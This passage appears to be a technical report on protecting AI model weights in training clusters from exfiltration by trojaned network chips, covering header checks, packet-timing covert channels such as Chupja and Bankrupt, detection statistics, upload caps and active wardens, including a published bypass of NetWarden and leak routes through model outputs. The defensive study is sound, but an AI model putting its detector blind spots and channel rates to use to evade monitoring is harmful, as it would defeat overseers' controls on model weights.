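| Path probe | The reply's addresses, which are the request's addresses swapped | The label that matches request and reply |
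| Port-status message | Which links are down, from the switches' logs | When the NIC sends it |

Control packets are much smaller than data packets, but a chip could send many of them, which is another reason to count each type separately.

### Comparing the two ends

The most informative test uses passive taps beside the sending and receiving NICs to compare the same packet's header at both points. With MRC, both taps have to be on the same plane, because a packet stays on the plane where it started.

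The destination queue pair and the sequence number identify most packets. At full speed on one connection, the sequence number repeats every 0.69 seconds, so the two recorders' clocks must agree much more closely than that. A retransmitted packet has the same sequence number as the original, but MRC's retransmission bit distinguishes them. If the NICs encrypt the traffic, the defender also needs the session keys.

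| Difference | Normal explanation | Suspect if the explanation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outer address has shifted | Each switch shifts it by 16 bits | A switch |
| Hop limit is lower | Each switch subtracts one | A switch |
| Congestion mark has appeared | A queue at any switch before the last | A switch |
| Contents are missing and priority is higher | Trimming by a congested switch | A switch |
| Flow label has changed | None in normal MRC operation | A switch |
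| Covered fields or contents have changed, ICRC is valid | In-network reduction, or a DPU set up to rewrite packets | **A switch or DPU that recalculated the ICRC** |
| Covered fields or contents have changed, ICRC is invalid | Damage in transit or a misconfigured DPU | The link or DPU |
| Both headers match, but disagree with the software's request or the permitted paths | An out-of-date log or path list | **The sending NIC** |
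| Both headers are correct, but the data reaches the wrong memory | A software fault | The receiving NIC |

The expected address is easy to calculate even though the switches erase part of it. The entropy value is still in the packet when it arrives, so the checker can rebuild the original address and shift it once for each switch on the route.

Congestion marks are harder to check because switches mark packets partly at random, so a checker can rarely identify a particular mark as wrong. In Araujo and colleagues' design, however, the last switch before the receiver never marks packets. A packet between two NICs on the same first-tier switch crosses only that switch, so any mark on it is an error. For longer routes, the checker can compare similar switches, whose marking rates should be close because MRC spreads traffic evenly.

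A defender with only one tap can still make part of the comparison. MRC receivers return the entropy value in their acknowledgements, so a tap beside the sender can compare the value sent with the value returned. A mismatch shows that some device changed or misreported the value, but not which one.

When the two ends disagree, the known routes help locate the cause. A connection with 256 paths over eight planes uses about 32 second-tier switches in each plane. The chance that four altered packets on one plane all crossed the same second-tier switch by coincidence is about one in 33,000, so if this happens, operators should tap both sides of that switch. If altered packets come through every switch of one model, the fault may be in the chip's design or its software. Cluster A, OpenAI's production cluster, has switch chips from both NVIDIA and Broadcom, so its operators could compare the two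 on the same job.

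## Test packet timing for hidden signals

A trojan can pass every traffic count and header check if it changes only the time each packet leaves. To detect this, a defender has to record when packets pass a point on the link and test whether the gaps between them are normal.

### How gaps carry a message

In the simplest timing channel, the sender and receiver agree on two lengths for the gap between packets, a short one for 0 and a long one for 1. The receiver measures each gap and compares it with a threshold. Each gap carries one bit, so the channel can't send more bits per second than the link sends packets.

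Queues in the switches lengthen some gaps and shorten others, which causes errors. If a fraction p of the bits arrive wrong and the errors are random, each gap carries at most

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With 10% errors the limit is 0.53 bits per gap, and with 50% errors it is zero.

A defender's instrument has to measure the same gaps, so its clock determines whether the signal is visible at all. A clock that counts in microseconds gives all the packets within one microsecond the same timestamp:

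| Link speed | Time to send 4,096 bytes | Packets per microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 3.3 µs | 0.3 |
| 100 Gb/s (one MRC plane) | 328 ns | 3 |
| 400 Gb/s | 82 ns | 12 |
| 800 Gb/s | 41 ns | 24 |

### The Chupja experiment

The main hardware result is Chupja, a timing channel that Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon of Cornell University built for *PHY Covert Channels* (2014). It works in the physical layer, the part of a network connection that turns bits into signals. A 10 Gb/s Ethernet link fills the space between packets with idle characters, each lasting less than a nanosecond, and Chupja sends its message by changing the number of them. These characters exist only in the physical layer, so software never receives them.

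*PHY Covert Channels* (Weatherspoon, Lee and Wang, 2016), a later talk on the same work, describes the sender as an experimental network card that let software control every bit on the link. The channel needed only 50 extra lines of code. The card sent identical 1,518-byte packets at 1 Gb/s, one every 12.2 microseconds. At one bit per packet, this gave the channel its rate of 81 kilobits per second.

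The packets crossed nine routing hops on the National Lambda Rail, a US research network that also carried 1–2 Gb/s of other traffic. According to Cornell's press release, *Making a covert channel on the Internet* (2014), the route ran from Ithaca through New York City, Cleveland, Chicago and Boston and back. The error rate depended on how far the sender shifted each packet. The last column applies the formula above:

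| Timing shift | Bits received wrongly | Most the channel could carry after error correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 µs | 36.7% | 4 kb/s |
| 0.4 µs | 39.1% | 3 kb/s |
| 0.8 µs | 28.1% | 12 kb/s |
| 1.6 µs | 8.9% | 46 kb/s |
| 3.3 µs | 1.3% | 73 kb/s |

The often-quoted result of 81 kb/s with under 10% errors comes from the 1.6-microsecond case. At 46 kb/s of usable data, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 6 milliseconds, and sending one NIC's 17.5 GB share of the example model takes 35 days.

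Lee and colleagues call the channel "virtually invisible", but they were considering detection by software on an ordinary server with an ordinary NIC. They concluded that administrators would need hardware that monitors traffic at a finer grain. A passive tap beside the sender, with a nanosecond clock, should be enough to detect the channel as they tested it. The recording would contain two clusters of packet spacings, at about 10.6 and 13.8 microseconds, instead of one around 12.2.

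Chupja is closer to a trojaned NIC than most published timing channels are, because the network card itself created the signal. But its traffic was much simpler than training traffic, since it was perfectly regular and used only a tenth of the link.

### What changes at 400 and 800 Gb/s

No test of Chupja at 400 or 800 Gb/s appears to be public, so its performance on a current training fabric has to be inferred.

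Faster links send more packets, so they have more gaps between packets that can hide data. A NIC that averages 50 GB/s sends 12.2 million packets a second. If each gap carried one bit without errors, the NIC could leak its 17.5 GB share in 3.2 hours.

A trojan would probably achieve much less, because a busy link has little idle time between packets. Delaying each packet on a full 800 Gb/s link by an average of one nanosecond would slow the link by about 2.4%. Chupja's 1.6-microsecond shift would leave a gap as long as 40 full-size packets. Much smaller shifts would be harder to detect, but switch queues would also distort them more before they reached a distant receiver.

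Defenders can now also time packets more precisely. *NetWarden* (Xing, Kang and Chen) uses a programmable switch that records each packet's arrival to the nanosecond, precise enough to separate packets 41 nanoseconds apart. Actual precision can be worse than the clock's resolution because high-speed links process data in blocks for error correction. It makes sense to test a recorder with a sender of known timing before relying on it.

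MRC complicates the measurement because it spreads a NIC's packets over up to eight planes. A defender can test the gaps between packets on each plane separately, but needs recorders with synchronised clocks to reconstruct the order in which the NIC sent them. Weatherspoon's group also developed a protocol that keeps neighbouring clocks within 25 nanoseconds of each other and all the clocks in a data centre within 100. Packets from a fully loaded 800 Gb/s NIC are between 25 and 100 nanoseconds apart, so the recorders for one NIC should be close together.

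### What the standard tests compute

**Distribution comparison** checks whether short, medium and long gaps occur in the usual proportions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes two samples and, for every gap length x, calculates the fraction F(x) of gaps no longer than x. Its result is the largest difference between the samples:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

With 5,000 independent gaps in each sample, the alarm threshold for D must be about 4.5% to keep false alarms to 1 in 10,000. With 244,000 gaps, the number in a 10-millisecond recording of a full 800 Gb/s link, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. A trojan that altered fewer than 0.6% of the gaps would usually pass. At one bit per altered gap, it could send up to about 150 kb/s, so passing this test once is weak evidence that a NIC is clean.

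**Regularity tests** check whether the variation in the gaps between packets changes over time. The defender divides the recording into windows, calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each, and finds the relative difference |σᵢ − σⱼ|/σᵢ for every pair of windows. The score is the standard deviation of those differences. On an ordinary network, a low score is suspicious because the variation changes more in normal traffic than in traffic carrying a simple hidden code. A low score would probably mean less on a training fabric, where normal traffic is also repetitive.

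**Entropy** measures how evenly the gaps between packets are spread over different lengths. The defender sorts the gaps into bins by length and calculates −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of gaps in bin i. Entropy can detect changes in the distribution of the gaps but not in their order.

**Entropy rate** measures how hard it is to predict the next gap from the previous ones. The usual estimate is the corrected conditional entropy:

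CCE(m) = H(m) − H(m−1) + u(m) × H(1)

Here H(m) is the entropy of sequences of m gaps, and u(m) is the share of those sequences that occur only once. The defender uses the lowest value over all m. Without the last term, long sequences would seem predictable just because the recording was too short to repeat them.

Berk, Giani and Cybenko (2005) proposed testing how close the traffic comes to the hidden channel's full capacity, because a sender that wants the highest possible data rate has to use each gap length between packets in a particular proportion. A trojan that sends slowly doesn't need to use those proportions, so the test could miss it.

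| Test | Channel it finds | Channel it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution (KS) | A few fixed gap lengths | One that copies the normal distribution |
| Regularity | A code with constant variation | One whose variation changes as normal traffic does |
| Entropy | An unusual spread of gap lengths | One that copies the normal distribution |
| Entropy rate | Gaps in an unnatural order | One that preserves most of the normal order |
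| Closeness to capacity | A sender using the channel fully | A slow sender |

These tests are still in use. *Hiding the Trees in the Forest* (2026) lists the KS test, entropy and corrected conditional entropy among the features that detectors extract from packet timing. Different channels disturb different features, so *Analytic Study of Features for the Detection of Covert Timing Channels* (Iglesias Vázquez, Annessi and Zseby, 2017) compares a selection of features on ten published covert-channel techniques.

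### How often the tests work

*Stealthier Inter-packet Timing Covert Channels* (Zander, Armitage and Branch, 2011) measured how well three of the features work together: the KS test, entropy and entropy rate. The researchers recorded online games, Skype calls, and other internet traffic that was mostly file transfers. They created a matching covert channel for each recording, then trained a classifier on 5,000 gaps from each.

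The first channel copied the normal distribution of gaps between packets. In theory, nobody can detect such a channel if each gap in the normal traffic is independent of the others. But in much of the recorded traffic, a gap's length was related to the lengths of earlier gaps, and the channel destroyed that relationship. The classifier, which relied mainly on entropy rate, caught about 80% of these channels while wrongly flagging 0.5% of normal connections.

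The second channel preserved most of the relationship between packet gaps. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier caught only about 9%. Re-timing the packets, which needs no detection, would probably be a better defence against this kind of channel.

Neither figure applies directly to RDMA. A training NIC at full speed sends 5,000 packets in 0.2 milliseconds, so data would be much easier to collect. But Zander and colleagues trained the classifier on examples of the channel it had to find, and a defender looking for an unknown trojan won't have such examples.

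### Training traffic as cover

Training traffic adds noise that affects both a hidden message and the tests for it. Researchers have measured some of its properties, but their effect on timing channels in training fabrics is mostly inference:

| Property | What researchers measured | What this suggests for timing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | Peaks over 60 times the average in a small training testbed | Average gap length means little, so test bursts and quiet periods separately |
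| Full speed or waiting | Healthy Spectrum-X NICs do one or the other in synchronised collectives | Medium-length gaps deserve attention |
| Queues | Moderate load delayed RDMA by only about a microsecond | Noise hides nanosecond shifts better than microsecond shifts |
| Congestion control | No measurement of its effect on these tests | A NIC has legitimate reasons to vary its gaps |
| Packet spraying | No measurement of its effect on these tests | A distant receiver has trouble recovering the original gaps |
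| Repeated steps | Traffic volume repeats closely, but timing less so | Earlier steps provide a rough baseline |

The queueing delay figure comes from *Bankrupt Covert Channel* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2020), which timed 64-byte RDMA reads on a small cluster, first with an idle network and then with links at about 70% of capacity. The 99th-percentile round trip increased by only 1.2 microseconds. Large collectives may cause much longer queues, so this is probably a low estimate for training.

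The defender can avoid most of this noise by measuring close to the suspect NIC. Zander and colleagues point out that an observer near the sender records gaps between packets that the network has barely changed. The trojan's receiver may be several switches away and gets the signal after queues and spraying have disturbed it. A tap beside the NIC therefore records a cleaner signal than the receiver gets, provided the recorder's clock is good enough.

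Training repeats the same collective operation at many steps, so a defender can record it each time and align the recordings at its first packet. The defender can then find the normal range for the gap between packets at each point in the operation. One step every 20 seconds gives 4,320 recordings a day. GPUs that start late shift whole bursts, so comparing the gaps within a burst works better than comparing when bursts begin.

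A clean baseline is hard to obtain. Xing and colleagues assume that the administrator already has timing data from known-good traffic. If the trojan is in the chip's design, no NIC of that model can provide that data, and another vendor's NIC may space packets differently for harmless reasons.

In a laboratory, the defender can repeat one transfer many times with different contents over a quiet link between two machines and compare the packet timing. A NIC's timing should not depend on the values it carries, unless it compresses them, so a consistent timing difference between contents would be strong evidence of a problem. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the NIC is clean, because a trojan may be inactive or may encrypt its message.

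### Timing channels made by software alone

Two experiments used only ordinary programs to create timing channels on untampered hardware, and tested whether performance counters would reveal the signal.

In Bankrupt, the sender and receiver run on different machines and never exchange a packet. Each has private memory on a third machine, which it reads over RDMA. To send a 1, the sender directs a burst of reads at one memory bank, a small unit of the third machine's memory. The receiver reads from the same bank and detects that its own requests take longer. A flow log would record each program's traffic with the third machine but no connection between the sender and receiver.

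On CloudLab, a public research cloud, Bankrupt carried 74 kb/s, and the receiver read 82.2% of the bits correctly. A slower version reached 96.8% accuracy at 51 kb/s. These rates count only the correct bits, but a receiver can't identify those without error correction, which would leave at most about 29 kb/s for the faster version and 42 kb/s for the slower one.

None of the InfiniBand counters that Ustiugov and colleagues inspected revealed the delays. The processor's counters weren't detailed enough because they measured traffic per memory controller rather than per bank. The attack added 0.31 GB/s of memory traffic when it sent only ones, compared with the 20–32 GB/s a single memory channel can handle. The researchers proposed adding a counter for each bank, which would probably reveal the attack but not who was responsible.

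Bankrupt is more likely to be detected in a training cluster than these results suggest. At 64 bytes per read, 0.31 GB/s is about 4.8 million reads a second, and a training job has little reason to send so many tiny reads to one machine. Comparing the traffic with a SigmaTrace log would show whether a program or the NIC made the requests. The NIC is unlikely to flag this traffic, since Kim and colleagues note that ordinary RDMA cards have no fine-grained detection of abuse.

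*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a similar channel over NVLink. The sender copies data between two GPUs to send a 1 and copies nothing to send a 0, while the receiver times its own copies over the same link. The channel reached 70.59 kb/s with 4.78% errors on NVIDIA V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, and 60.71 kb/s with 1.86% errors on older P100 GPUs.

NVLink has "user" counters, which show only a program's own transfers, and "total" counters, which include those of every program on the link. A defender who reads the total counters can therefore see traffic that a job doesn't account for, but an attacker can read them too. Zhang and colleagues used the counters and transfer delays together to identify which of 18 programs, including ten deep-learning models, was running, with F1 scores (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) of up to 97.8%. NVIDIA has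 released a driver update that lets operators restrict access to the counters.

The experiments covered only the first two generations of NVLink and not NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in newer servers, so the data rates may not carry over. The result still shows a gap in network monitoring, because a tap on the training fabric can't record NVLink traffic. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes another channel of this kind, in which a program on one GPU slows another GPU's reads from the server's main memory.

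### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 NICs with 100 connections each, and a defender tests all ten million connections every hour. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the test raises

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms an hour,

or 24,000 a day. If one connection has a real timing channel and the test catches it 80% of the time, an alarm has less than a 0.1% chance of being real. Even this is optimistic, because Zander and colleagues' classifier reached 80% only at a false-positive rate fifty times higher. At that rate there would be 50,000 false alarms an hour.

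Requiring several alarms in a row from the same connection helps a great deal if the errors are independent:

| Positive tests required | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching a channel detected 80% of the time | Chance for one detected 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 80% | 9% |
| Two in a row | 0.1 | 64% | 0.8% |
| Three in a row | 0.00001 | 51% | 0.07% |

False alarms probably won't be independent of one another. Xing and colleagues note that congestion can cause them, and a link may stay congested for hours, so the same connections would keep failing the test for a harmless reason. A defender should compare repeated alarms with congestion marks and link failures before treating them as evidence of a trojan.

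Testing fewer connections also reduces false alarms. If the exposure map narrows the search to 10,000 connections on NICs that both handle weights and have a link out, the same test produces one false alarm an hour, which a small team could investigate.

In NetWarden, the switch sorts the gaps between each connection's packets into a few length ranges and compares the totals with normal traffic. Software then runs the KS test on the exact gaps, but only for suspicious connections. The prototype could track up to 200,000 connections on a switch with 100 Gb/s ports, and its checks added at most 101 nanoseconds of delay. It works on TCP, so a version for RDMA would need new code and a new baseline.

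If a connection still fails after these checks, the next step is to move a tap and a precise recorder to the NIC's links. If the switch recorded unusual gaps that the tap doesn't confirm, the switch's timestamps are the likely cause.

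## Limit and clean what leaves the cluster

Traffic counts, header checks and timing tests can all miss a carefully designed trojan. A defender can still limit how much data leaves the cluster and clean the traffic that does leave, without having to recognise the hidden signal. A bandwidth cap holds outgoing traffic below a fixed rate, which makes stealing a large model slow. An active warden rewrites and re-times passing packets to destroy signals hidden in their headers and timing.

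### Why the size of a model helps the defender

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so an upload limit too loose to protect emails or source code may still be enough to protect a model. Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, compares the size of a model's weights with the total data its inference servers would send out over the model's lifetime. If that total is smaller than the weights, a limit on total uploads could prevent theft even by an attacker who controls every server.

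Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to spend a training budget efficiently, a developer trains a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. If customers used the model for far more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects a lab's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. Many of the tokens processed in use are prompt tokens, which never have to leave the data centre.

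Compression reduces the output further. The developer runs a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected network. The weaker model can predict much of what the stronger one writes, so the servers inside send only corrections to its predictions, and the servers outside use them to rebuild the full text.

Greenblatt's example is a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total:

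| Bits sent per token | Total output | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (no compression, vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens) | 1,700 TB | 17 times as large |
| 1 (an experiment with small models did slightly better) | 100 TB | Equal |
| 0.1 (Greenblatt's optimistic case) | 10 TB | One tenth |

The number of tokens is the most uncertain part. Cankaya and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces 200 million tokens a second. At that rate, it would write all 8 billion books in 46 days. Even at 0.1 bits per token, it would need to send 20 Mb/s, which is enough to carry out a 1 TB model in 4.6 days. Greenblatt gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful defence.

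The argument is stronger for a training cluster on a single site. As long as the checkpoints stay inside, its routine output is mostly logs, test results and status reports, which are tiny compared with the weights.

### Caps in use and in draft

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would have great difficulty completing the theft before someone noticed. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting limits forced its staff to find out what data was leaving and why.

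The announcement gives no rates, and a brief search in late 2026 found no later public update. The measures mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, but a state would be more likely to plant a trojan in a network chip.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) addresses that stronger attacker, planning for an operation with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024 for protecting model weights. The draft puts every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the enclave, and the limit must hold even if nobody detects the theft.

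The draft suggests keeping the necessary output small by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, combining results before sending them, and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. It still requires bandwidth accounting and monitoring for hidden messages, with the cap as a backstop if they fail. It lists the maximum rate as an open question. It also says operators need other controls if the required output isn't much smaller than the model.

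### What a cap counts and what it leaves out

A cap limits the number of bits that leave per second, whatever they contain. If a trojan adds packets, they use the same allowance as the job's own traffic. The defender therefore doesn't need a baseline of normal traffic and won't get false alarms. Under a cap of R bits per second, sending S bytes takes at least

T = 8S / R seconds.

| Cap on all outgoing traffic | Time for 1 TB | Time for the 140 GB example model |
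|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 80 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days | 31 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 13 days |
| 100 kb/s | 2.5 years | 130 days |

These times assume the thief uses the whole allowance. That would stop all legitimate traffic, which someone should notice quickly, so a thief avoiding notice would take longer.

A cap on outbound data doesn't separately count information carried in the headers or timing of permitted packets. Hiding a message in a packet's header doesn't make the packet longer, so it uses no extra allowance. Encoding a message in the gaps between packets sends no extra bits.

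The cap still slows both methods, because it limits the number of packets. At 10 Mb/s, a link can send about 830 packets of 1,500 bytes a second. If each had 16 free header bits, the hidden channel would carry 13 kb/s and take 19 years to send 1 TB. With the smallest Ethernet packets, the same link could send about 14,900 a second and leak 1 TB in about 13 months, so it makes sense to limit packets per second as well as bits per second.

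### How long a slow leak takes

Chupja, the timing channel from the Cornell experiment, ran at 81 kb/s. At that rate, sending 1 TB over one link takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 81,000 bits per second = 99 million seconds,

or about three years. If 100 links leak at the same time and each sends a different part of the model, it takes about 11 days. These figures ignore transmission errors. With the 46 kb/s that would remain after error correction, the times rise to 5.5 years and 20 days.

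A smaller target changes the result just as much. The table uses the full 81 kb/s:

| Target | Size | One link | 100 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 500 billion parameters, two bytes each | 1 TB | 3.1 years | 11 days |
| The same model at four bits per parameter | 250 GB | 286 days | 2.9 days |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, two bytes each | 140 GB | 160 days | 38 hours |
| The same model at four bits per parameter | 35 GB | 40 days | 9.6 hours |
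| A collection of source code | 10 MB | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |

Greenblatt expects that attackers who can run programs in the data centre could compress the weights by some constant factor. They could also train a smaller model to imitate the large one and steal that instead, but this would occupy many GPUs for a long time and be hard to hide. A trojan in a NIC has much less computing power than a GPU, so it might be able to do simple rounding but could not train another model.

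Caps protect source code less well than model weights because code is much smaller. RAND warns that algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, can leak through low-bandwidth channels and could save a rival years of work. A cap that makes stealing 1 TB take a year still allows about 250 kb/s, enough to send 10 MB of code in just over five minutes. Encryption keys and passwords are even smaller. A cap sized to protect weights does almost nothing to protect code, keys or passwords, so they need other protection.

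Greenblatt also suggests a way to disrupt slow theft of the weights. Reordering a model's neurons consistently doesn't change its answers, so the operator can shuffle them at regular intervals. A thief who collects the model over several months then gets pieces that don't fit together, unless the device sending them can undo each shuffle. Training also changes the weights, which may have a similar effect, though late in a run the changes may be too small to ruin the copy.

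### How an active warden cleans traffic

An active warden receives each packet and sends out a new signal in its place. This removes anything hidden in the physical properties of the original signal, including the idle characters that Chupja used. The warden can then clean the packet in four steps.

With **field replacement**, the warden overwrites the header values that a sender can choose and sets unused fields to zero. For example, when a server in the cluster connects to an outside machine to fetch a dataset, it picks a source port from about 28,000 possible numbers, and this choice could carry almost 15 bits. The warden replaces the port with a random one and stores both numbers in a table. When the reply arrives at the random port, the warden uses the table to restore the original. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the table needs about 200 bytes per connection.

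The random numbers have to come from a source that the attacker can't control, or they would become a hidden channel themselves. Cankaya and colleagues use two generators. Each commits to a number before either reveals its number, and the warden combines the two with exclusive-or, so neither generator can determine the result alone. The scheme is meant for an inspector and an operator who distrust each other, but a defender worried about trojans could use it with generators from two suppliers.

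In an MRC network, the most important field to replace would be the path's entropy value. A warden would have to choose a new permitted path, rewrite the address to match, recalculate the ICRC and restore the original value in the acknowledgement. None of the wardens described below does this.

**Padding** makes every packet the same length by adding filler to short ones, so length can't carry a message. The warden then has to encrypt the packets, or an observer could tell the filler from real data.

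**Fixed-schedule release** removes the sender's timing. The warden stores arriving packets and sends them at times set by its own clock. The sender can still signal by varying the number of packets in each storage window. Cankaya and colleagues consider a 100 Gb/s link with 200-byte packets and a 10-millisecond window. Each window can hold up to 625,000 packets, so the count could carry log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, which gives 1.9 kb/s at 100 windows a second. To close this channel, the warden sends the same number of packets in every window, adding dummy packets where needed.

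**Fixed packet order** deals with a much larger channel. When packets from many connections share a link, the sender can choose which connection goes first. The order of n distinguishable packets can carry

log₂(n!) bits.

For ten packets, this is about 22 bits. If all 625,000 packets in a window came from different connections, their order could carry about 11 million bits, or 1.1 Gb/s. At that rate 1 TB would leave in two hours, but this is an extreme upper limit because a real link would have far fewer connections. A warden that releases packets on schedule in their order of arrival would leave this channel open. Cankaya and colleagues instead give each connection a fixed number of places in each window and have the warden set the order. The sender can then signal only by opening and closing connections.

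The main drawback of re-timing is delay, which matters much more inside the cluster than at its boundary. A link to the outside world can tolerate an extra 10 milliseconds. Inside the training fabric, a ring all-reduce over 64 GPUs has 126 rounds, each dependent on the one before, so a wait of up to 10 milliseconds per round could add 1.3 seconds to a single operation. A warden on the fabric would need much shorter windows, so the cluster boundary is the more practical place to start.

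### NetWarden: built, then bypassed

NetWarden, which Xing and colleagues built on a programmable switch, tests the timing of traffic and also cleans it. It rewrites the headers of all the traffic it protects, but changes the timing only of connections whose packet gaps look suspicious. In tests, an attacker on a server tried to leak an encryption key through packet timing. Without a defence, the receiver read more than 80% of the bits correctly when the sender shifted packets by over 20 microseconds. With NetWarden, it read about half of them correctly, no better than guessing.

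NetWarden also did well on headers. It closed channels in the packet identifier, the TCP sequence number and the acknowledgements, but only reduced a channel in the receive window from 16 to 2 bits per packet. The receive window is the field in which a receiver reports its free memory. It affects how fast the sender may transmit, so a warden can't just overwrite it with a fixed value.

Delaying packets makes TCP slow down, so Xing and colleagues added a way to compensate. The switch acknowledges data before the receiver does, which keeps the sender going at full speed, and stores a copy in case the data gets lost. In a test with data-centre workloads, they compared the time that transfers took:

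| Defence against timing channels | Average increase in transfer time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Re-timing alone | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Re-timing with early acknowledgements | 0.06% | 1.8% |

The prototype could inspect traffic at full speed but could re-time only a small part of it, because a server beside the switch had to store the delayed packets and its software could handle only 4.5 Gb/s.

*Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings* (Wang, Mittal and Rexford, 2021) found two problems with NetWarden. The switch doesn't check every part of a packet that the receiver checks, so the traffic it measures can differ from the traffic the receiver accepts. An attacker can use this difference to avoid detection, and NetWarden then leaves the packet timing unchanged. The second problem is that, after the early acknowledgements, the switch discards the receiver's real ones along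 with any data they carry. In half an hour of traffic from a university campus, 18% of web connections had acknowledgements that carried data.

The bypass is the more serious problem for a defender looking for an unknown trojan. A warden that cleans only suspicious traffic depends on timing tests that a well-designed trojan may pass. Cleaning every packet avoids this dependence but adds more overhead. NetWarden's method of preserving performance relies on how TCP reacts to acknowledgements, so it would have to be redesigned for RDMA.

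### IOValve: a constant stream between servers

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a warden that does treat all traffic alike. The warden is meant to let customers process confidential data in a cloud with software they don't trust. It runs on a BlueField-3 DPU, the server's only connection to the network, and works with ordinary training programs through an NCCL plugin.

The program on the server puts outgoing data in a buffer in the server's memory. The DPU checks this buffer regularly and copies any new data into its own memory. At fixed intervals, it sends an encrypted message of fixed size to each partner server. If there is no data to send, or the partner has no room for it, the DPU sends a dummy message, which the partner discards. Someone watching the link sees the same traffic whether the server is busy or idle.

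Keeping the outgoing data in the DPU's own memory closes a timing channel. Otherwise, a program could send a signal without sending a packet, by overloading the server's memory to delay network traffic. In a test with ordinary RDMA, overloading the memory raised the average round trip from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. With the data in the DPU's memory, the average rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. The KS statistic, which measures the difference between two distributions, fell from its maximum of 1 to 0.069.

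Lee and colleagues measured the cost on two servers joined by a 100 Gb/s cable:

| Test | Effect of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Delay of a single message | 1.8 to 2.8 times as long |
| Large collective operations, over 30 MB | 19–39% lower throughput |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters | 2.1–4.1% longer |
| Generating text with Llama 3 8B at the best batch size | 1.4% lower throughput |

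Fine-tuning slowed much less than the network did because the GPUs spent most of their time computing. Each server had one older GPU, a Tesla P40, and data went through the server's main memory instead of over GPUDirect RDMA. Faster GPUs would spend less time computing between exchanges, so the slowdown on a current training cluster could be much larger. Each server also needs a constant stream to every partner, and in the test each server had only one partner.

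IOValve protects against software on the server, and Lee and colleagues explicitly trust the hardware. A trojan in the DPU could read the data before encryption and change packets after the padding and scheduling. Protecting against a trojaned NIC would require running the same functions on a separate device from another supplier, placed between the NIC and the network. Lee and colleagues rejected a separate box partly because the cloud provider would normally control it, which isn't a problem for a company that owns its cluster.

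### The Secure Gateway Device: a design on paper

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines all the cleaning steps except padding every packet to the same length. It would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world, at a point where traffic from the internet has been decrypted.

Nobody has built the device. The researchers simulated it in Python at about 39 Mb/s, over 2,000 times slower than one 100 Gb/s link. They argue that the parts already exist, since stock exchanges use fast programmable network devices to timestamp trades and NetWarden rewrites headers at full speed. That makes the design plausible, but it doesn't show that the parts would work together. The researchers call for tests by security specialists.

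They estimate what could still leak through the finished device:

| Remaining channel | Estimated rate | What it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per window, if it isn't fixed | 19 bits per 10 ms, or 1.9 kb/s | 1 TB in about 130 years |
| Packet order, if it isn't fixed | Potentially very high, with no figure given | Possibly a whole model |
| Opening and closing connections | Low, with no figure given | Short messages |
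| Wording of model outputs | 40 Mb/s from 200,000 GPUs | 1 TB in 2.3 days |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | A 256-bit key in about five hours |

The estimate for failures assumes that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has 96 unexpected failures a day. An attacker could send about 13 bits with each failure by choosing where it interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens.

Model outputs are by far the largest remaining channel, because a warden can't replace the words a customer has asked for the way it can replace a port number. Re-running the model to check its outputs doesn't fully close this channel, because such checks have to tolerate small calculation differences, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows. Cankaya and colleagues use that work to estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still escape in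 the worst case, where the attacker controls every answer. Changing answers without spoiling them would be harder for a network chip than for malicious inference software, and a cluster used only for training doesn't send answers to customers.

### Whether the controls cover every way out

A cap or warden works only on the links it covers, so the defender should check that it covers every exit on the exposure map, including backup and remote-maintenance connections. A forgotten 1 Gb/s management link could carry 1 TB in 2.2 hours, however strict the cap on the main connection is.

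The cap also has to apply to the total across all outgoing links. If 100 links each have a limit of 1 Mb/s, together they can send 100 Mb/s, and the time to send 1 TB falls from 93 days to 22 hours. The easiest way to enforce a total is to send all outgoing traffic through one or a few narrow links.

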